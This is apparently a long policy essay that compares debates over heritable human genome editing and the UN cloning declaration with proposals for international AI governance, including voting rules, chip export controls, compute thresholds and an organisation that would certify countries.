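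Saying how anyone would recognise a consensus is harder still. Françoise Baylis, a philosopher who helped to write the 2015 statement, is the condition's most persistent defender, but she admits in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (Baylis, 2017) that she has no complete answer. She suggests studying communities that already decide by consensus. In one account she cites, the Navajo discuss a matter until everyone agrees or the opponents no longer think their view is worth pressing. Quakers can go ahead without every member fully agreeing, if the meeting discerns a common direction. At a women's peace camp, consensus meant that nobody felt misunderstood or denied a proper hearing.

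These practices differ on whether one objecting community can block a decision. Under the Navajo rule, a determined minority could hold out forever, while under the peace camp's rule it is entitled only to a hearing. All of these practices come from groups whose members meet face to face and have to go on living together, so the members have stronger reasons to give way than governments on different continents do.

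### Legitimacy, or a veto in disguise

The case for the condition is that embryo editing affects many people besides the scientists and clinics that want to go ahead, who are a small group with something to gain. A child born from an edited embryo has not consented, nor have that child's descendants. The 2015 organisers also warned that an alteration would be difficult to remove from the population and would not stay within one country. Baylis adds a practical argument, borrowed from the World Economic Forum, that rules on a new technology are more stable when the people affected have helped to think about them.

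Carolyn Riley Chapman, a bioethicist at New York University, thinks the condition of broad societal consensus cannot be met. In the Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don’t Expect ‘Broad Societal Consensus’*, she lists disagreements that more discussion is unlikely to settle. Some people give an embryo the same moral status as a person. Some fear that editing would devalue the lives of disabled people, and others see a duty to improve children's genes if we can. She still wants public engagement, but expects governments, investors, scientists and well-organised wealthy groups to have the most influence over what happens.

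Baylis replied that societies have reached this kind of consensus before, on the 14-day limit for embryo research and on the ban on reproductive cloning. In *An Elusive Consensus*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Robert Cook-Deegan adds the example of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which became widely accepted after fierce early debate. He also lists embryo research, fetal tissue research and abortion, where decades of argument have produced no consensus. IVF is an awkward example for defenders of requiring consensus first, because people came to accept it while clinics were already using it and healthy children were growing up. Such a rule would have deprived them of that evidence.

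Macintosh believes that requiring consensus would work as a veto even if nobody intended one. People tend to prefer existing arrangements, and bad news influences them more than good. A moratorium makes a world without edited children the existing arrangement, and He Jiankui's experiment supplies the bad news. She therefore thinks consensus is unlikely even for the most sympathetic uses. American law adds an obstacle, because one Congress cannot require a later one to reach a two-thirds majority before repealing a moratorium, so politicians would have to go by opinion polls instead. She would let the FDA review applications for safety and efficacy while the public debate continues.

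Macintosh's plan would keep out dangerous treatments, but it would also shift the burden of persuasion from supporters of editing to opponents. The 2015 condition holds editing back until its supporters have persuaded society, whereas her plan lets a treatment that passes the safety review go ahead unless opponents persuade Congress to stop it. Neither default is neutral, and a drafter has to choose one even if the text avoids the word "consensus".

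Xafis, Schaefer and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome modification through novel political, ethical, and social lenses*, want to abandon the phrase for a different reason. In 2017, 689 million people lived on less than $1.90 a day, and someone struggling to feed a family cannot take part in a debate about embryos. Calling a consensus "broad" would hide the fact that these people were left out. This is a good objection to the word, but a weaker objection to consulting widely, because a decision by regulators alone leaves out the same people and many more.

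In *Germline genome editing*, some of the same researchers (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) propose that a smaller group of scientists, clinicians, ethicists and others close to the field maintain an "informed adaptive consensus" and revise it as the evidence changes. Journals, funders and fertility clinics would then apply it. Such a consensus is achievable partly because the group leaves out many of the people who disagree. In AI, the equivalent experts mostly work for the companies whose products they would be judging.

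### How genetics made the question smaller

Official reports gradually moved from asking whether heritable editing should happen to asking when. In 2017 the American academies concluded that trials "should be permitted" for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. Baylis calls this an about-face and complains that it left the public to discuss only whether editing should go beyond treating disease to enhancement, or improving traits in people who would be healthy anyway. *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing* describes the same shift in other international reports, as well as a series of Dutch public dialogues whose organisers still asked whether to use the technology at all. The organisers did not aim for unanimity or a simple majority.

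The commission of 2020 narrowed the question further. According to Macintosh, its pathway covered only cases that met three conditions:

- the parents carry mutations that cause a serious disease through a single gene;
- they produce no unaffected embryos, or so few that at least one cycle of IVF with embryo testing has failed;
- the edit produces a sequence that is common in the population and does not cause disease.

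These conditions are much easier to apply than "good for society", because a clinic can count embryos and a laboratory can compare sequences. The last condition also excludes many enhancements without requiring a definition of "enhancement", since a new or rare sequence does not qualify.

The condition about embryos makes the eligible group very small. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) gives the example of cystic fibrosis. When both parents are carriers, each embryo has a 75 per cent chance of not having the disease. If the couple has five embryos, the chance that all five are affected is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. Every embryo would inherit the disease only in exceptional cases, such as when both parents have it.

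Each of these lines is still unclear in some cases. Chapman asks whether a raised risk of cancer in adulthood is serious enough to justify an edit. She also notes that the same edit could treat one person and enhance another. Lowering cholesterol, for instance, would bring a child who was going to inherit dangerously high levels into the normal range, but it would give an average child an advantage. Cook-Deegan, reviewing Robert Klitzman's interviews with people who had tried the alternatives to editing, writes that embryo selection and adoption are more likely to fail than to succeed.

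In 2018 Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics set no categorical limit on the purpose of a genome edit, but it wanted broad public debate first and would rule out any use likely to increase social division or disadvantage a group. *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* proposes extending this principle to social harms in general, and concedes that this would make it less specific. Xafis and colleagues add that nobody could satisfy a ban on all new inequality, because even if a treatment were free, some parents would decline it and their children would be worse off than those who had it.

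### Disability, fairness and price

Many disability-rights objections concern the idea of a "serious" condition. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* describes a fear that editing would make people less accepting of differences and narrow what they regard as normal. Chapman adds that society may provide fewer accommodations for disabled people once reproduction involves more choice. Cook-Deegan praises an essay by the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, who describes how she has flourished partly because of the genetic condition she was born with. A committee that lists serious conditions should hear from people like her before assuming they would rather have been born without their conditions.

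But people affected by genetic disease do not all agree, and some want heritable editing as soon as possible. Cook-Deegan remembers from his medical training the agony of the parents of two infants with Leigh syndrome, a disorder that usually kills within a few years. Telling those parents that society values diversity would not have addressed their concerns.

Licensing a therapy does not ensure fair access to it. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge recall that the organisers of the 2023 summit called the cost of existing somatic therapies "unsustainable" and asked for a global commitment to affordable access. Casgevy, a sickle-cell therapy, went on sale in the United States at a list price of $2.2 million, but most people with the disease live in sub-Saharan Africa. The FDA had no power to consider how many of them could afford it.

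Xafis and colleagues suggest a test from economics for changes that help some people and hurt others. If the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, the change could leave nobody worse off, but only if the winners actually compensate them. For example, if an edit helped rich children compete for university places, they might gain enough to compensate the children who lost out but never do so.

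### The cloning treaty that became a declaration

Between 2001 and 2005 the UN tried to turn a moral consensus against reproductive cloning into a treaty. Hardly any government defended the practice, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. But governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research, often called therapeutic cloning, in which scientists take stem cells from a very early embryo and never start a pregnancy. Some saw this as a promising route to new treatments, while others saw it as creating human life in order to destroy it.

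The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records that in December 2001 the General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning alone. By the autumn of 2003, Costa Rica had submitted a draft treaty against all human cloning, and its allies, including the United States, Italy and Spain, had put forward a resolution with 45 sponsors. The 14 sponsors of a rival resolution, among them Britain, China, Japan and Brazil, wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each state decide whether to allow cloning for research.

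That November, Iran moved on behalf of the Islamic states to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed 80 to 79, so the committee voted on neither text. The full Assembly cut the delay to one year, but the deadlock continued, and at the end of 2004 the states settled for drafting a declaration. Kaan and colleagues explain the split partly by interests, since many of the countries that rejected the declaration had scientists whose work it would have affected. Other governments acted on religious beliefs.

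The declaration asks governments to outlaw every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). A government can read "inasmuch as" to mean "because", which condemns all cloning, or "to the extent that", which leaves room for some. Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning* reports how states dealt with the ambiguity. South Africa abstained and said it saw no conflict between the text and therapeutic cloning. China voted against, partly because people might misunderstand the text as covering every form of cloning. The British delegate also voted against, called the declaration a non-binding political statement and said it would not change British policy.

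The British delegate blamed the failure on countries that would not let other states permit controlled research. Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reports that all members had agreed on the terms of a treaty first proposed in 2001. This probably overstates how close they came, because the UN's record contains rival drafts and no agreed text. Still, a ban on reproductive cloning alone would have had far wider support than the declaration received. Almost everyone opposed reproductive cloning, but because some countries held out for a ban on all human cloning, the UN produced a non-binding declaration instead of a treaty.

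### One vote, three results

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 of the 191 members were absent. Whether this counts as wide agreement depends on the rule used, since the 84 votes in favour were 71% of the yes and no votes but 44% of the full membership.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of yes and no votes | 84 ÷ (84 + 34) | 71 per cent; passes, even if the threshold is two-thirds |
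| Majority of all members | 84 ÷ 191 | 44 per cent; fails |
| Consensus, meaning that no state objects | 34 objections | Fails |

Ten absent states later told the UN how they had meant to vote: seven in favour, one against and two abstaining. Including them raises the first figure to 72 per cent and the second to 48 per cent, which changes no result. Opponents had already dismissed the text after a similar vote in committee. Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005) reports their view that so many votes against and abstentions deprived it of influence.

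The balance of votes would look different again if it were weighted by population. China and India, then home to more than a third of the world's population, both voted against. Each had one vote, the same as San Marino, which voted in favour.

Consensus also becomes much harder to reach as a group grows. Suppose each of 191 governments is 99 per cent likely to accept a text and decides independently of the others. The chance that none objects is 0.99¹⁹¹, or about 15 per cent. Real governments often follow one another, which improves the odds, but a single government that gains from delay can still block agreement.

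Support can also change quickly. Spain sponsored the total-ban camp's resolution in 2003 but voted against the declaration less than two years later. An agreement based on how many governments support a position should therefore specify when to recount them.

### South Africa asks again

South Africa's ethics council withdrew its guidance on heritable editing in 2025, and a national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026 began the wider consultation that critics had wanted. Participants discussed whether heritable editing should ever be allowed, a question the American academies had moved on from in 2017, but reached no decision. Wits University's account of the meeting lists unequal access, eugenic misuse and the effects on people with genetic conditions as issues to examine even if the technique becomes reliable. It also warns against pursuing a single "best" baby.

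Citing a recent South African court ruling on choosing a baby's sex through IVF, the lawyer Donrich Thaldar argued that heritable editing is part of the reproductive autonomy protected by the constitution, so the state would have to justify any restriction. This reverses the 2015 condition, under which supporters of editing have to make their case first. Yet he and his colleague Sheetal Soni also called for a legislative process that does not presume an outcome. People with firm views on editing can still want a fair procedure, so procedure is a more promising subject for agreement than values.

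### AI separates the benefits from the harms

In the rare cases that the 2020 commission considered, the same family would receive most of the benefit from an edit and bear most of the physical risk. With AI, the benefits and risks often fall on different people. According to allAfrica, Mottley agreed in Bridgetown that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. The bank's customers would be harmed by a model that a foreign company had built and released without asking them.

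Even people who use the same model may not get equally good or safe results. allAfrica reports that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A health chatbot that helps people in London could therefore harm people in Bridgetown.

The economic test that Xafis and colleagues apply to genetics shows why adding up gains and losses is not enough to decide what is good for society. Suppose an AI agent that answers customers' calls saves firms in one country $10 billion a year and costs call-centre workers in another $4 billion in wages. The two countries together are $6 billion better off, so the agent would be approved if only the total mattered. But the second country is worse off unless the first pays it at least $4 billion a year, and no institution exists to collect that money. The fund for AI capacity that Guterres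 has proposed would not replace lost wages.

### Three attempts to describe good AI

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which member states adopted in 2021, comes closest to an international definition. It is soft law, like UNESCO's earlier declaration on the human genome. It sets out four broad values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful and just societies. It also lists more specific principles, including fairness, privacy and human oversight, and opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

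Small states' demands in Barbados concern power more than values. Mottley complained that they seldom get a say in the rules they live under. Guterres observed that 111 of the countries at July's Geneva dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. Compensation from AI companies and a switch to cut off their models would let a government protect itself without first agreeing with others about what is good.

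Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
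4. People can trust that AI is "a force for good", that it serves science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

An inspector could check the second and third. The fourth would be much harder to apply, because most uses of AI have nothing to do with science or medicine, and governments may disagree about whether a group is a bad actor or political opposition. The first has a similar gap, since a military system can do exactly what one government wants to the citizens of another. Agreement will be difficult in any case. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Politico, names American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles.

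Suppose a police force wants cameras that scan every passer-by's face for wanted criminals. Critics could call this mass surveillance and cite UNESCO's text against it, while the police could reply that they are looking for a few named people. Mottley's switch would let the government turn the system off, but would do nothing for the people being filmed. The cameras would satisfy the first three guardrails of the Compact if officers could override the system, the supplier reported its errors and outside experts tested it, but people would still disagree about whether the cameras were "a force for good".

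### Four ways to write the clause

Defining "good" more exactly than these texts do will lose signatures, while a definition broad enough for every government to sign will leave most disputes open, as "human dignity" did in the cloning declaration. *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* adds that only the applications and effects of a technology are good or bad, not the technology itself. A complete definition would therefore have to cover thousands of uses of AI. A statement of values can help people interpret the rest of an agreement, but nobody should have to satisfy it to get a licence.

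**Banning only the harms that everyone already condemns** has a better record. In 1982 an American presidential commission published *Splicing Life*, a report on human genetic engineering. According to Cook-Deegan, it dealt with decisions that particular agencies would soon face and could make without resolving the larger questions. NIH and the FDA then built an oversight system before the first review of gene transfer plans in 1988. The cloning talks suggest that an agreed ban should also be kept separate from any related practice that is disputed.

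For AI, a short list of bans could begin with helping someone make a biological weapon. Autonomous weapons would be harder to agree on. Guterres calls machines that choose whom to kill "absolutely unacceptable", but he also says that two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to weaponise AI. A ban would therefore need the agreement of those with the most to give up. They would also argue about how much human involvement stops a weapon from being autonomous, much as governments argued about research embryos. A short list of bans would not address harms spread thinly over many people, such as lost wages or bad medical advice in a creole language.

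An agreement can instead **leave values to the states**. This would have suited the cloning dispute, because Britain could have licensed research that Costa Rica prohibited. The approach works when the effects of a policy stay within the country, but Xafis and colleagues give an example from fertility medicine where they do not. A country where parents have no strong preference for boys or girls can allow sex selection without upsetting its sex ratio, but its clinics can also treat wealthy couples from countries that ban sex selection because parents there do have a strong preference. AI services cross borders more easily than patients do. An agreement could leave domestic uses, such as the police cameras, to each government and set common rules for uses that affect people elsewhere, but it would then not help people endangered by their own government.

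The remaining choice is to **specify a fair procedure** and accept the result. One possibility is a citizens' assembly. Organisers choose its members by lottery to resemble the population, and the members hear evidence from several sides, discuss it and vote on recommendations. Ireland used one for abortion, a subject on which Cook-Deegan sees no consensus after decades of debate. In 2017 its 99 members recommended changing the constitutional ban, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. The country reached a decision without consensus, and opponents of the change had been able to argue against it at every stage.

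Xafis and colleagues welcome plans for a global citizens' assembly on genome editing because its organisers promise a conversation without claiming it will produce a global consensus. In an assembly with real influence over AI, random selection would rarely give small countries a seat. If a lottery among the world's 8.2 billion people filled 100 seats, each seat would represent 82 million people. Barbados has about 280,000, so one of its citizens would appear in roughly one assembly in 290. Small countries would need reserved seats, which would make the assembly fairer to countries but less representative of the world's population. Poor members would need pay, interpreters and childcare.

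Assemblies also take months, so they should judge kinds of use, such as AI that decides which employees to dismiss, instead of particular models that companies will soon replace. Whoever writes an assembly's question has a great deal of power over the answer. Baylis complained that the academies in 2017 had changed the question from whether to edit embryos to how far to go. A government could do the same by asking an assembly which safeguards the police cameras need, without asking whether the police should have them, so the members should be able to rewrite the question.

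A treaty can combine these approaches by banning a few uses outright, leaving domestic uses to governments, and having an assembly decide on new kinds of use that affect people across borders. It has to set the voting rule before any vote, including whether abstentions and absent members count, because afterwards each side will prefer the calculation that favours it. It also has to say whether a disputed use may go ahead while the assembly deliberates. This can be allowed under conditions if the model is hosted, but open weights should not be released until the assembly has decided, because nobody can recall them.

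## Making states and companies comply

A voting rule determines what an agreement permits, but someone still has to enforce the agreement. He Jiankui's gene-edited twins were born in 2018 even though international committees had condemned such experiments and many countries had banned them.

### Who knew about the edited babies

He Jiankui was a biophysicist in Shenzhen without a medical licence. *The Untold Story of the 'Circle of Trust'* (Cohen, 2019) recounts that he met the first two couples in June 2017 to discuss joining his trial. The men in the trial had HIV, and Chinese rules barred them from IVF. According to the Science History Institute's *The CRISPR Babies* (2025), this gave the couples a strong reason to agree, since the trial was a way round the ban. Couples who withdrew would have to repay the cost of their treatment.

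Many people outside the study could have raised the alarm. Cohen reports that a public relations specialist whom He had hired later listed five dozen who knew or suspected what he was doing. They included leading scientists in China and the United States, business executives and at least one Chinese politician, according to RNZ (2019). *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) describes emails in which the Nobel laureate Craig Mello objected to the experiment, though he remained an adviser to He's company. It was not obvious whom any of these people should have told. "There's no police," says Kiran Musunuru, the gene editing expert who checked He's data for the Associated Press, in the Science History Institute's podcast.

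Journalists exposed the experiment. A source tipped off the Associated Press in April 2018, a second supplied details in August, and MIT Technology Review broke the story on 25 November, after He Jiankui posted an entry in a Chinese trial registry. Four days later the Chinese government ordered his team to stop work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018).

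In December 2019 a district court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended, and that all three pleaded guilty. Prosecutors showed that the team had forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples. Two women became pregnant and gave birth to three babies.

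A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice, because none of the three was qualified as a doctor. International norms already treated implanting edited embryos as wrong, but China did not make it a specific crime until 2021, so the court relied on an ordinary offence that happened to fit. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by requiring each member to create the matching offences in its own law before the agreement takes effect there.

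### A birth arranged through Mexico

Two years before the twins were born, John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, avoided a national rule without openly breaking it. He treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disorder. The FDA could not consider an application for mitochondrial replacement, so Zhang's team made the embryo in New York and sent it to Mexico for transfer to the woman's womb. A boy was born in April 2016.

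This was jurisdiction shopping. Zhang said that Mexico had "no rules", although Mexican legal scholars later argued that federal health regulations forbade the procedure. In 2017, when Zhang was advertising the technique to other patients, the FDA sent him a letter telling him to stop. The letter mattered to him because his clinic was still in New York.

An AI company can choose a lenient jurisdiction more easily, because its customers do not have to travel. It could train a model in one country, run it in another and sell access everywhere. But a company with offices, staff and paying customers in a strict country still has something to lose there, as Zhang did. The strict country loses that leverage if the developer publishes the model's weights from abroad and has no business there.

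### Levers that work indirectly

Much of the restraint on geneticists comes from other people's power to withhold what they need, most clearly research money. Since the 1990s, Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and NIH said in 2015 that it would not fund embryo editing. Private investors can fill the gap, as they have for the embryo-editing startups. Frontier AI companies do not depend on grants, but they sell to governments, which could write safety conditions into their contracts. This would work best on companies that get a large share of their revenue from those contracts.

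Journals can refuse to publish. In 2015 Nature and Science turned down a paper by Junjiu Huang, who had used CRISPR on human embryos that could not develop into babies. MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018) reports that journals objected to the ethics and the thin science, but an obscure English-language publication in Beijing then printed the paper. The refusals denied Huang some prestige but did not keep the work secret. Journals faced a harder choice over He Jiankui's paper on the CRISPR babies, which was still unpublished a year after the births, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019). AI companies announce results on their own websites, so the nearest equivalent of a journal is a service that distributes models, such as Hugging Face or an app store. It could refuse to carry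 a dangerous model, though the developer could look for another host.

A fertility doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise, and a clinic can lose its licence. Regulators lack this power over laboratory scientists. AI engineers need no licence, and requiring one would do little good because hundreds of people may contribute to a model, so it is more practical to license the company.

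Patent owners can also restrict how a technology is used. The Broad Institute, which holds important American patents on CRISPR, forbids its licensees to use the method to edit the human germline. It can sue for breach without waiting for a new law. But patents expire, apply only in the countries that granted them and deter only people who expect to be sued. AI developers write comparable restrictions into their terms of use. A developer that hosts its model can enforce them by closing the user's account, but if the weights are open, it would have to find the user and go to court.

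The American budget clause on embryo editing is an unusual way to enforce a restriction, but one of the most effective. It forbids the FDA to spend money on acknowledging an application for a trial in which a human embryo is intentionally given a heritable modification, and the law then treats the application as never received. This blocks all such trials without formally banning them, but only because nobody may start one without going through the FDA. American AI companies need no permission to train or release a model, so a law that stopped officials from reading their paperwork would reduce oversight of them.

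### What the WTO said about modified crops

Trade rules can support or undermine a restriction. In the late 1990s the European Union (EU) stopped approving new genetically modified crops, although its own law provided for approvals. Six member states also kept national bans on crops the EU had already approved. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay and that the national bans were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether a country may require approval before import.

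The EU argued that the panel should take the Cartagena Protocol into account. The panel declined, because the complaining countries were not parties to it. States that join an AI treaty could face the same problem if they restrict models from a country that has stayed out.

AI models would probably fall under different trade agreements from seeds, since many are sold as services. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, think that well-designed restrictions could be lawful, because the main agreements allow exceptions for safety and national security. A restriction might still have to pass a "necessity test", which asks four things:

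1. How important is the public interest that the restriction protects?
2. How much does the restriction contribute to protecting it?
3. How severely does it limit trade?
4. Is a less restrictive alternative reasonably available?

A government would find it hard to defend at the WTO a ban on open weights that its residents can download anyway. It has a stronger case if it publishes a risk assessment, decides by a deadline and applies the same rule to its own companies. International standards would also help, because WTO law favours technical rules based on them. However, the threat of losing at the WTO has weakened since its appeal body lost its quorum in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments. A losing state can now delay a ruling by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear.

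### Chips and data centres

Advanced chips are a control point for AI that has no real counterpart in genetics. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and they come from a few suppliers, whereas the materials for a CRISPR experiment are cheap and widely available. A government that controls chip exports can affect companies it has no power to prosecute.

The United States tightened its controls on 19 November 2026. Earlier rules concentrated on shipping chips, but a Chinese company could use chips in a third country over the internet, a form of jurisdiction shopping in which only data crosses the border. BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the Commerce Department, said that the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions in this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main changes:

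- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Data centres that work together as one count as one.
- The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived.
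- Data centres already serving them above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for some American buyers.

The limit corresponds to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, these chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take them about a year, and one of 10²⁶ operations more than ten years. A customer who stays under the limit at one site therefore could not quickly train a very large model there, but might rent several unconnected sites and use each for a different stage of the work.

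This control works because the American government can pressure whoever sells or holds the chips. It does not extend to the finished model, and the same rule formally removed a January 2025 export classification for model weights. The control also serves American security rather than any agreed safety standard, so a Chinese company could pass every safety test and still be refused the chips.

### Small training runs, capable models

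Several laws use compute to decide which developers to regulate. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Compute is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, and data centre records can help an inspector check the figure.

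On 4 December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This is a strong reason not to rely on a 10²⁶ threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He added that a 10²⁶ threshold on its own had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which it thinks may bring more of its own models under regulation than most rivals' models. That counts in the proposal's favour, though only the company could verify the training figures behind it.

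A lower threshold would also go out of date. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore offset a little over two years of these improvements.

The disclosure is most damaging to international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls it bad news for plans that would monitor large computing clusters and assume that smaller ones cannot produce anything dangerous. A reply points out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more computing power. The reply is fair, but others may later do with a smaller cluster what one company does with a large one this year.

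Another possible metric is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies set limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but notes that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

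Compute is still useful for deciding whom to examine. A regulator could require developers who exceed a low compute threshold to register and submit to tests, then set restrictions based on the results. It would also need the power to examine a model below the threshold when other evidence suggests the model is dangerous.

### When breaking the rule pays

Breaking a rule is profitable when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. To use invented figures, if a company would earn an extra $400 million by releasing a model three months early without a required test, it would profit from skipping the test unless the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught came to at least $400 million.

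| Situation | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does breaking the rule pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak inspection | 25 per cent | $1 billion | $250 million | Yes |
| Better inspection | 50 per cent | $1 billion | $500 million | No |
| Weak inspection, larger fine | 25 per cent | $2 billion | $500 million | No |
| Better inspection, fine paid five years later | 50 per cent | $1 billion, worth $497 million today | $249 million | Yes |

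The last row assumes that the company discounts future money at 15 per cent a year, so a $1 billion fine paid after five years of appeals is equivalent to about $500 million today. A regulator that can suspend sales at once may therefore deter more than one that can impose a huge fine eventually. California's law caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which would not deter a company that stood to gain $400 million, even if detection were certain.

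The calculation leaves out reputation, lawsuits and the harm the company might do to itself. It also treats the company as a single actor with a single budget. He Jiankui went to prison, a penalty that an employer cannot serve on someone's behalf. Making named executives personally responsible for what they tell the regulator could have a similar effect at an AI company.

### An organisation that certifies countries

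A state can fine companies that operate in it, but no similar authority can fine a state that tolerates bad conduct. Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, designed an International AI Organization (IAIO) to address this. It would cover only civilian AI.

1. The organisation writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
2. Each member puts the standards into its own law. It might license three things: training runs above a certain size, the companies that carry them out, and large data centres.
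3. The organisation examines whether the country has adopted the rules and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country. It does not certify companies or models.
4. Members refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.
5. In a stricter version, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified at all.
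6. Countries without a capable regulator can ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, but they still impose any penalties themselves.

Punishing a rule-breaker usually harms whoever does it, so each state hopes that another will. Under the fifth step, the restriction applies automatically, and a state that wants to spare the offender has to change its law and risk losing its own certificate.

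The United States helps enforce international aviation safety standards. Its aviation authority checks whether other countries meet them and can keep out airlines from countries that do not. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, though better laws do not prove that criminals launder less money.

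Certifying countries also helps keep company secrets within the country, because international staff would not have to inspect the leading laboratories. But the organisation would then get most of its information about those laboratories from a government that may want to protect them.

The import rule is much harder to apply to software than to aircraft, because officials can see which airline owns a plane but cannot tell by looking at a car whether its designers used an uncertified model. The rule could still bind companies that have to keep records and face auditors, such as banks and carmakers, but it would do little about individuals who download open weights. The proposal's sample threshold for licensing a model, 10²⁴ operations, is well below most figures in current debate, and it was expected to be revised as algorithms improved.

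### If a major power stays out

Suppose a large country's AI companies earn $60 billion a year in the member states, and joining would cost them $30 billion a year in delays and lost business. If every member enforces the trade restrictions, staying out costs the companies all $60 billion, so the country joins. But businesses in the member states want the country's models. If members that account for $35 billion of those earnings grant exemptions, staying out costs only $25 billion, and the country does better outside. Trager and colleagues concede that if one key state left the stricter version, it could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement.

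The United States would be the hardest country to exclude. Its companies provide many of the best models, and its government controls exports of the chips that other members need. Members could not threaten to cut off its chips, and a ban on American models would hurt the members too.

Excluding China would be easier but might have less effect. The United States already restricts China's access to chips, so China has little more access to lose. Chinese developers also publish strong models that people in member states can download. Joining might bring China few rewards, because under the proposal certification would be necessary for receiving chips but would not guarantee them. To attract China, members would have to promise something in return for certification, such as chips for approved civilian uses, and the American government would have to keep that promise.

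*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews what happened when states broke or left security agreements. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. International inspectors then confirmed violations, and sanctions followed. In 2015 Iran accepted limits in exchange for sanctions relief, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped complying. Russia ended inspections under its nuclear arms treaty with the United States and suspended its participation in 2023. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to find the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which defectors revealed.

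In these cases, as in He Jiankui's, insiders or outsiders with a grievance often discovered what the official system could not. But a breach that is discovered may still go unpunished. If inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of finding a state's breach, the governing board a 50 per cent chance of condemning it, and members a 50 per cent chance of then applying the penalty, the state has only a 20 per cent chance of being punished. For a state with a veto on the board, the chance is close to zero however good the inspectors are.

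### What Washington and Beijing have said

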